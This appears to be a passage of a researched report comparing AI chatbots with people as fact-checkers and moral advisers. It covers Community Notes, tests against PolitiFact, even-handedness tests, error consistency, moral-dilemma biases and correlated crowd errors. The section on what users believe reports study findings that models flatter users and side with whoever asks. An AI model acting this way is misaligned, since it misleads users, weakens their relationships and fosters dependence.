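X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is close to the balanced crowd that Allen and colleagues studied, except that the volunteers choose what to work on.

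Since September 2025 AI programs have also been able to write notes, while people still do all the rating, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed. According to Indicator, a news site, AI programs wrote about 11% of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits them with 86% growth in the number of notes rated helpful, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed a note.

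For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these programs and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence and wrote 1,614 notes, all labeled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

A rating of "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. In Li and Bakker's model, the advantage was about 0.095 among left-leaning raters but only 0.012 among right-leaning ones, although they describe the notes as doing better across the political spectrum. The AI notes did especially well on health and on conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

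X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because the program could only start after enough users had flagged a post, and late notes get fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score. The difference in how many would have qualified for display was not statistically significant.

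These results are good evidence that an AI system can write notes that people of different political views accept, but an accepted note can still be inaccurate. Raters said the AI notes were more neutral in tone and cited better sources, which makes a correct note more convincing but also makes an error harder to spot. The system being tested also included the human raters, whose votes kept most AI notes from appearing. Someone who asks a chatbot directly has no such filter.

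Grok is much faster than the notes on X. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the notes that X eventually displayed typically appeared about seven hours after the first question. Only 3.3% of the doubted posts ever got a note, so for most posts that a user might doubt, the realistic alternative to Grok is her own judgment or a web search.

### Tests against published fact-checks and news

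DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had checked. The newest models were from early 2025. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that it lacked information. The main measure, macro F1, has a maximum of 1 and averages performance over the six labels, so a model can't do well by always picking the most common one.

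Without web search, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and reasoning models were hardly better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. A sensible person would also look up that article, and doing so helps anyone who wants to know what PolitiFact concluded. But the higher score is weak evidence that GPT-4o could assess a claim nobody had checked yet.

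DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, which raised the best score to 0.90. They infer that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't support that inference, because a model could get most labels right by copying PolitiFact's verdict. Each summary ended with the verdict, and the right summary was nearly always among those supplied.

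A six-point scale is also hard for people. In Costabile and colleagues' experiment, the human crowd could consult web pages but still chose the exact label for fewer than half of the statements. Poor scores on this scale therefore don't show that models are worse than laypeople, and no laypeople judged the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' study.

Newer chatbots do well on ordinary questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 88.1% over two weeks of questions about emerging stories. Gemini 3 Flash got about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. But in January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims spreading online, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The difference is probably due mostly to the questions.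 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, picks claims that have already misled people, which are closer to what a worried user would ask about.

Breaking news is especially hard to fact-check because reliable reports may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok struggled in June 2025, when X was full of old pictures of other wars and AI-generated footage of fake strikes. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that models did worse in languages with less representation in their training data, and warned that tests on English political claims may make them look more reliable than they are.

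Results can also differ between versions of the same chatbot. The British charity Full Fact tested Gemini, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through the connection that software developers use, and found that they sometimes gave false answers about wars, AI-generated images and the royal family. When Full Fact later checked the claims on Gemini's website, they were "consistently debunked". Full Fact says it can't tell which version people get in an app.

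### Who decides what is true

Nearly all of these scores measure agreement with professional fact-checkers. In practice, saying that a model is more accurate than ordinary people therefore means that it agrees with fact-checkers more often than ordinary people do. The comparison still relies on experts for the answers.

An accurate model can still disagree often with a fact-checker. Suppose that fact-checkers label posts true or false, that each is right 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two of them will agree on 62.5% of posts (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A model that was always right would agree with each of them only 75% of the time, and a model that agreed with them 62.5% of the time would be right on 75% of posts, the same as a professional. So Grok-3's 57.9% is best compared with the 59.3% among professionals, not with 100%. However, if Grok and the professionals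 tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement will make Grok look more accurate than it is.

Another problem is that fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 organisations rated only 8% of claims true, and that the median was 1.1% among organisations with at least 500 checks. If 8% of the claims in a test are true, a model that always answers "not true" will be right 92% of the time. Grok rated about half of the posts that X users asked about as true, so on those posts the same model would be right only about half the time. A model's score on published fact-checks can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the claims people doubt.

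The selection of claims to check can also have a political pattern. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that, among the statements American fact-checkers checked, false ones were more likely than true ones to mention Democrats, but it found no significant difference for mentions of Republicans. This could mean that more falsehoods about Democrats were circulating, or that fact-checkers looked harder for them. Either way, a model could learn that statements mentioning Democrats are more likely to be false, and score a few points higher without any other information about the claims.

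This matters most to people who distrust fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans considered fact-checkers biased. Showing such a person that a chatbot often agrees with fact-checkers gives her little reason to trust it. Her distrust may still be unjustified. Fact-checkers usually publish their evidence, and anyone can look up the court record or budget figure they cite. For many claims, checking that evidence would be a better use of her time than comparing average scores.

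### Values and the example of AI optimism

Disputes about values don't have even an imperfect answer key, so some researchers compare a model's opinions with the public's instead. A match doesn't prove that the model is right, because a model that matched public opinion perfectly in 1960 would have expressed views on marriage and race that most people now reject.

The reverse mistake is to assume that a model is wrong because it differs from the public. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which language models such as GPT-4 expressed much more positive attitudes than people did towards artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI. The finding suggests that chatbots could gradually make the public more optimistic, but it doesn't show whose attitude is better justified.

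Experts agree with the models, but that may not settle the question. A Pew Research Center survey found that 69% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the American economy, compared with 21% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. The two groups were almost equally pessimistic about elections, with 11% of experts and 9% of the public expecting a positive effect. Experts know more about the technology and have underestimated its progress less than the public has, but knowing how fast AI will improve is different from knowing how a hospital or a job market will respond. They also chose to work on AI, often for companies that profit from it.

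An attitude to human-level AI also combines a forecast with a value judgment. Two people may both expect it by 2030 and agree that it will make most goods cheap and most jobs unnecessary, but one looks forward to this and the other dreads it because they disagree about how important work is to a good life. Their forecast could come true without settling that disagreement, and the same is true when a person and a chatbot disagree in this way.

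### How companies test for even-handedness

Accuracy can't be the standard for disputes about values, so AI companies test whether their models treat the two sides alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses paired prompts. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, strengthens health care, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens it. An AI grader then compares the two answers. If one is three full paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the model gets a low score for even-handedness.

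The test also measures how well a model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. It needs to track refusals because a model that refused every political request would treat both sides alike but be useless to both.

In *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on 1,350 pairs than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. OpenAI does its own testing and, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), says GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models. That doesn't show how much bias remained or how GPT-5 compared with other companies' models. All of these models are now at least a year old.

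An obvious objection is that the companies are grading their own models. Anthropic used Claude as the grader, and published its results while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. To its credit, Anthropic released the method so that others could repeat the test, and had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The score therefore depends partly on the grader's standard of fairness, and Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

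These tests also have no human baseline. An average person asked to write both essays about the Affordable Care Act would probably put more effort into the side she agreed with, and the best models may well be fairer. Users may get less balanced answers than the scores suggest, because someone who makes her opinion clear may get a reply that flatters it.

### When even-handedness and accuracy conflict

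A model can be perfectly even-handed and still often be wrong. If one user asks for the case that vaccines cause autism and another asks for the case that they don't, two equally long and well-written essays would get a perfect score for balance, even though the first would argue for a false claim.

Conversely, accurate verdicts can be unequal. Suppose party A's politicians post 100 claims, of which 60 are false, and party B's post 100, of which 40 are false. A perfect fact-checker marks 60 of A's claims false and 40 of B's, and A's supporters complain of bias. If the fact-checker tries to satisfy them by marking 50 claims from each side false, it must mark at least ten of A's false claims true and at least ten of B's true claims false. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 90% at best, and those 20 errors all favour party A.

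Grok and Perplexity rate posts by Republican-leaning accounts more harshly. This is consistent with earlier findings from both professional fact-checkers and crowds, so it is plausible that the posts really are less accurate. The difference could also reflect which posts people chose to ask about, or a bias that the chatbots share with the fact-checkers. The unequal rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to check whether the chatbots wrongly reject true posts from one party more often than from the other.

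Choosing sources involves the same conflict. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited sources that had high reliability ratings and leaned left. They suggest this could reflect a bias in the models or the search, or a real correlation between accuracy and political leaning among the available sources. A developer who required equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning sources might have to include less reliable ones, while selecting only for reliability would mean trusting whoever assigned the ratings.

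Even-handedness doesn't conflict with accuracy when it means applying the same standard of evidence to everyone and accepting whatever totals result. Anthropic's paired prompts come close to this when both prompts concern values, since a fair-minded person can write an equally good case for each side. But many political requests also involve factual disputes. The death penalty debate is partly about what murderers deserve and partly about whether the penalty deters murder, where one side's evidence may be weaker. A good answer might have to favor one side on deterrence while staying balanced on what murderers deserve, and grading for equal depth and engagement could penalize its treatment of deterrence.

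## How model errors differ from human errors

A chatbot and an ordinary person can get the same number of questions right but get different ones wrong. A chatbot will seldom correct a user whose mistakes it shares. It can correct her more often if its mistakes differ from hers, but then she can't judge when to doubt it by how hard she finds a question.

### Measuring whether two reasoners fail on the same questions

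Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It starts from the share of questions on which two reasoners are either both right or both wrong. Two accurate reasoners will often both be right by luck alone, so the measure corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

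Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reasoners' accuracies. The result, κ (kappa), is 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, 0 if their mistakes overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if their mistakes overlap less.

Suppose Priya gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Her brother and two chatbots also get 80 right. The expected agreement is 68% in each case (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the actual overlap varies:

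| Priya compared with | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | κ | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | 76 | 16 | 8 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Chatbot A | 65 | 5 | 30 | 0.06 | 93% |
| Chatbot B | 60 | 0 | 40 | −0.25 | 100% |

Priya gains little from checking her answers with her brother. When he agrees with her, the answer is right 83% of the time, barely more than her own 80%. When chatbot A agrees with her, the answer is right 93% of the time, even though chatbot A is no more accurate than her brother. When chatbot A disagrees with her, each of them is right half the time, so she has reason to look further but not to change her mind.

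Chatbot A's mistakes are also harder for her to anticipate. Of its 20 wrong answers, 15 are on questions she gets right, and many of those questions probably seem easy to her. Her brother misses only four of the questions she gets right.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure, κ, to image-recognition networks, the oldest from 2012. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. Another network was designed to imitate the visual system of primates, but its errors matched people's no more closely, and its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs didn't make more human-like mistakes on these pictures, though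 they did on silhouettes.

None of those networks was a chatbot, so the figures can't be applied to chatbots. They do show that a system can get better at a task without its errors becoming more like people's.

The measure is harder to interpret when one side is far more accurate, as the best models of late 2026 often are. Suppose a person gets 60% of questions right and a model gets 95%. Even if the person misses every question that the model misses, they agree on 65% of questions, compared with 59% expected by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.15. A better figure for a user is the number of questions the model gets wrong that she would have got right. If their errors are independent, there will be about 3 of these per 100 questions, compared with 38 that the model gets right and she gets wrong.

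### Biases that models share with people

People judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that all taxis are vehicles and some vehicles are electric, so some taxis are electric. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the electric vehicles could all be buses. The same argument with "submarines" in place of "electric" is obviously flawed. In an older experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

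*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on newly written problems of this kind. People and all of the models did better when logic and belief supported the same answer. The arguments people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. On much simpler problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models both did well and belief had little effect on accuracy.

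Lampinen and colleagues also used a classic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

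Like people, the models tended to do better with realistic rules, but their mistakes were different. They gave more correct answers than people did and chose the two matching cards less often, but they more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as the F. The difference in mistakes is less certain than the shared bias, because it depended somewhat on how the researchers turned the models' probabilities into answers.

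A chatbot with this bias is poor at catching a bad argument for a plausible conclusion, since it will tend to accept the argument for the same reason its user did. The models in this experiment are several years old, and newer models are clearly better at formal reasoning, as o3's near-perfect score on the law school logic puzzles showed. But those puzzles rarely have conclusions that anyone already believes, so they are weak evidence about this bias.

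*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives more recent evidence that people and models make similar errors. The researchers changed a single word in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the right answer changed too. (An invented example is putting ice cream in the oven instead of the freezer.) These changes caused similar failures in people and models. When people later retook some of the questions they had got wrong, their accuracy was moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.60. This suggests that many of their errors were not just lapses of attention.

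### Failures on tasks that people find easy

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether users could safely check a chatbot's answers only on hard questions. They gave five kinds of task to 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and changes to a text, such as listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They used a survey to estimate how many people would fail each question.

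The models got fewer answers right as questions became harder for people, so a user's sense of difficulty gives some indication of whether a model will be right. But the models also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions. Zhou and colleagues describe how someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers might then see it fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the same sum is written as "3913 + 92 =".

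In a second survey, people judged whether a model's answers were right. They reliably caught mistakes only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Mistakes had also become less obvious. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, while GPT-4 nearly always gave an answer. Models trained to follow instructions therefore gave more right answers than earlier models, but also more wrong answers that looked plausible.

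In the paper's title, "reliable" means that users can predict where a model will fail. A user who can't check the answers may reasonably care more about accuracy, which improved. In the earlier example with routine questions and traps, the important change is that the traps became harder to recognise.

These models are from 2023 or earlier, and none of them reasons at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of similar failures by 2024 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples were selected, so they can't show how common the failures are. Kelly and colleagues' test of simple questions, described earlier, gives a better picture of current models. By November 2026, this difference from people had nearly disappeared in the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but not in the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

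Models have also become less sensitive to wording, but unevenly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed consistently when the instruction varies slightly. For instructions about the number of words, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% under the stricter measure, while the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. A good answer to one wording is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability for Qwen3-32B than for GPT-5.

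### Defining a concept without being able to apply it

Exams rely on people misunderstanding things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the mistake with one question. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this predictability is why an exam can test a whole subject with a few questions, and that the method may fail with language models.

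Mancoridis and colleagues define a "keystone" for a concept as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. If models can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand it. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

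"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% when asked to edit one. When asked to recognise examples, they answered a little over a quarter of the questions wrongly. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because its scale sets guessing at 100%.

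In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. A person would be unlikely to give this combination of answers, except through carelessness.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's answers were consistent with one another. A model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with 0.66 compared with 0.46, in another test in which models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers.

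Mancoridis and colleagues have strong evidence that the models often failed to apply concepts they could define, but the claim that people would fail much less often rests mostly on common sense. They judged that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Plenty of students can recite a definition but not use it. Some of the psychology questions asked whether Reddit posts showed a particular bias, and a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might misjudge some of those too.

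As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gets 95% on one sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another from the same source. But the score doesn't establish that the model can apply the same knowledge elsewhere. If a person passes a statistics exam, we expect her to notice when a newspaper mistakes a correlation for a cause. The same score gives us less reason to expect this of a chatbot, and arguments about contested claims often require people to recognise a familiar mistake in an unfamiliar setting. The size of this difference depends on the model. The seven in the study were all released by early 2025, so their failure rates aren't estimates for the models of late 2026.

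### What the user believes and what is true

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon," and then asks, "Do I believe that?" The answer is yes, even though the belief is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduces KaBLE, a test built around this distinction between what someone believes and what is true. Its tasks include confirming the speaker's own belief, confirming someone else's belief, and tracking what one person knows about another's knowledge. Each task has versions with true and false claims. Models often failed to acknowledge a user's belief when the claim was false.

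In conversation, people rarely confuse what someone believes with whether it is true. They can report that an uncle thinks the Moon landings were fake without endorsing or refuting his view. A chatbot that can't do this reliably will be bad at explaining what each side in a dispute thinks, which is one of the more useful things a user can ask it to do.

Models may fail partly because they correct falsehoods when nobody asked them to. KaBLE's belief questions use the verb "believe", while *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) tests 18 verbs and compares instructions that require, allow or forbid fact-checking. According to its full title, the answer "depends on how you phrase it". If so, a user can probably get a better answer by saying she wants to know what someone believes, not whether it is true.

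Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means accepting a user's view too readily. It is close to the opposite of correcting a user when the chatbot shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that models endorse users' conduct more than people do. In its experiments, people who dealt with a flattering model were less willing to repair a conflict with another person than those who dealt with a more neutral one. Yet they rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

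When a chatbot sides with whoever is asking, its errors depend on who asks. Suppose two flatmates quarrel, one of them is in the right, and each separately asks the same chatbot who is right. If it sides with each of them, one of its two verdicts is wrong, even if it would have judged a neutral description of the quarrel correctly.

Friends flatter too, so the chatbot may be no worse than whoever the user would otherwise have asked. But a friend often knows both flatmates and may have to keep living near them, while the chatbot has only one side of the story unless the user supplies the other. The user can partly avoid this problem by describing the dispute without revealing which side she is on. The experiments date from 2025, so they don't measure how much current models flatter users.

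### Moral advice that changes with the wording

For disputes about values, researchers can at least check whether an adviser gives the same advice when only the wording changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in a 2025 study. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative US sample, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

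In the dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, exaggerating a human tendency that psychologists call omission bias. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. People showed no such pattern, which is why Cheung told 404 Media that this second bias was surprising. Both results held up in an experiment with 474 more people and in another that used everyday disputes from Reddit.

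The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version trained to be a chatbot showed them strongly. They didn't appear in the version trained only to predict text, or in a third version trained on data from psychology experiments. Developers therefore seem to have introduced the biases by accident while teaching the model to behave well.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he will do it unless you stop him, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in one case and die in the other. These are the results for four of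 the eight models:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The larger Llama model did much better than the smaller one, and Lee and colleagues found the same for two other pairs of models. Omission bias shouldn't be the only measure, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely recommended inaction twice, but it often recommended intervening twice, which is just as inconsistent about what should happen to the deer. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a similar point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

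The percentages are higher than they would be for a typical set of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models answered "no" to both questions in about 30% of these, compared with 17% in a random sample of all the scenarios. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the larger models are now less biased than an ordinary person. Answering "no" to both questions also isn't always a mistake, since someone might think the decision belongs to the friend and refuse to interfere either way.

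Answering "no" to both "Do you approve of this?" and "Do you oppose this?" is hard to defend unless you have no view. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) looked for this kind of inconsistency in 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, with various reasoning settings. The study separated a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from preferences for whichever option comes first or last and for affirming whatever the question proposes.

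Every model showed at least one of these biases in every setting. With its extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined bias towards "no" and the last option that was 91% of the maximum. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang reversed the question. But when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it strongly tended to affirm, choosing "approve" when asked if it approved and "oppose" when asked if it opposed. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small biases. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones, so this difference from people has persisted into 2026, though its form varies by model.

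Huang also let the models give their decisions in free text. These decisions closely matched the models' ratings on a numerical scale, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The models' underlying judgments were thus much more stable than their yes-or-no answers. A user who wants moral advice should probably ask for a decision with reasons rather than a one-word answer.

Reasoning models may give different advice from chat models, as well as more consistent advice. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. OpenAI's o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time, no 30.7% of the time, and otherwise avoided a clear answer. Two people asking GPT-4o would have received opposite advice about a quarter of the time. o1-mini's answers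 to this dilemma no longer showed the bias towards inaction, but whether that is an improvement depends on one's moral views.

Comparisons of this kind are sensitive to small details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about how closely models match human morality could not be upheld. A result that depends on one format is weak evidence that models and people judge alike or differently.

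### A difference in kind or a difference of degree

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that lists of errors miss the main point, because people and language models produce judgments in fundamentally different ways even when the judgments match. They identify seven differences: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. For example, a person who says a stove is hot may have touched one, while a model has only learned from text. The researchers use the word "Epistemia" for when plausible language replaces evaluating evidence, so that readers feel they know something without having judged it.

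Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that Epistemia persists even if a model's outputs are accurate and well calibrated, because the model still has no internal means of checking its claims against the world. Better models therefore wouldn't refute their thesis, but this also limits what a user can learn from it. She has good reason to believe a source that is accurate and well calibrated on the questions she asks, however it produces its answers. People already rely on thermometers and tide tables, which don't evaluate evidence. An encyclopedia can also give readers the feeling of knowing something without judging it themselves.

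*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects that the comparison between people and models is unfair. The comparison credits people with outside sources of correction, such as colleagues, instruments and libraries, but describes the model in isolation. It also attributes abilities to people in general, though they have them to different degrees and often use them badly. Someone repeating a rumour about a politician, for example, usually hasn't checked whether it is true either. The paper accepts that people and models differ, but argues that the differences don't explain how they together come to trust the right or wrong sources.

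The evidence suggests that some differences between model and human errors are only matters of degree and that newer models are narrowing them, but this isn't true of every error. The best models now rarely fail at simple tasks, and larger models show less omission bias than smaller ones from the same family. But inconsistent answers to reversed questions remain common in 2026 models, with no steady improvement from one release to the next. Cheung and colleagues found this bias in a chatbot but not in the text predictor from which Meta built it, so it doesn't seem to result from lacking a body or experience, and a different kind of training might remove it.

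How a model reaches its judgments matters most because it affects how the model will do on unfamiliar cases. The complaint in *Beyond Epistemia* also suggests studying this by giving people and models the same resources. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) proposes such an experiment on the credibility of news sources. People would get a search engine, retrieved documents and rating instructions like those available to the model. Researchers could then see whether people rely more on what they find and models more on their training, and whether both show confirmation bias.

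A person and a model might give a well-known newspaper the same rating, the person because she looked up its record of corrections and the model because its training text mentioned the paper's good reputation. Their ratings could differ sharply for a site that appeared last week, because the model's training text wouldn't mention the site, while the person could still notice that it names no editor and gives no address. A model that searched and read the results could notice this too.

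## Errors shared by many users and many models

The comparisons so far each involve one model and one person. When millions of people ask the same model questions, it also matters whether they are all wrong about the same things.

### Two towns with the same error rate

In two hypothetical towns of 1,000 people, everyone gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right. In Ashby, people's mistakes are scattered, so about 50 residents are wrong on any given question and the majority is always right. In Barton, everyone asks the same chatbot and accepts its answer, so all 1,000 residents are wrong on the same one question in 20.

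The average resident is equally accurate in both towns, so comparing a model with the average person doesn't distinguish the towns. But someone in Ashby who has doubts can ask a neighbour, and if the neighbour agrees, the chance that both are wrong is about 1 in 360. In Barton the neighbour always agrees, and the chance that both are wrong is still 1 in 20. If residents vote according to their beliefs, Ashby never adopts a policy because of a false belief, while Barton does so on one issue in twenty.

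For private matters the difference may be small. Mistakes about removing wine stains, for example, ruin the same number of shirts in both towns in the long run. But mistakes about the safe dose of a common painkiller may send everyone they harm in Barton to the hospital in the same week.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives two conditions for a choice between two options. Each person must have the same chance of being right, above 50%, and whether one person is right must be independent of whether the others are. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For an odd number of people, n, who are each right with probability p,

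P(majority is right) = sum over every k above n/2 of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

If 25 people are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time. If they all instead vote as a model tells them, and the model is right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority's accuracy falls from about 85% to 80%.

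Both conditions can fail. If each person is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a popular misconception, the majority of 25 people is right about 15% of the time, so one person chosen at random would be a better guide.

Independence fails more often. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because they may have read the same misleading article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts, noise and heat among the causes that make people right or wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and replace it with weaker assumptions, under which large crowds are still better than small groups but never infallible.

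### How many independent people a crowd is worth

A simple formula estimates how much shared error costs a crowd:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's mistake gives no information about whether the other is mistaken, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. The share of a crowd of n people who are right varies from question to question, and correlation multiplies the variance of that share by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the size of a group with independent errors whose share would vary just as much.

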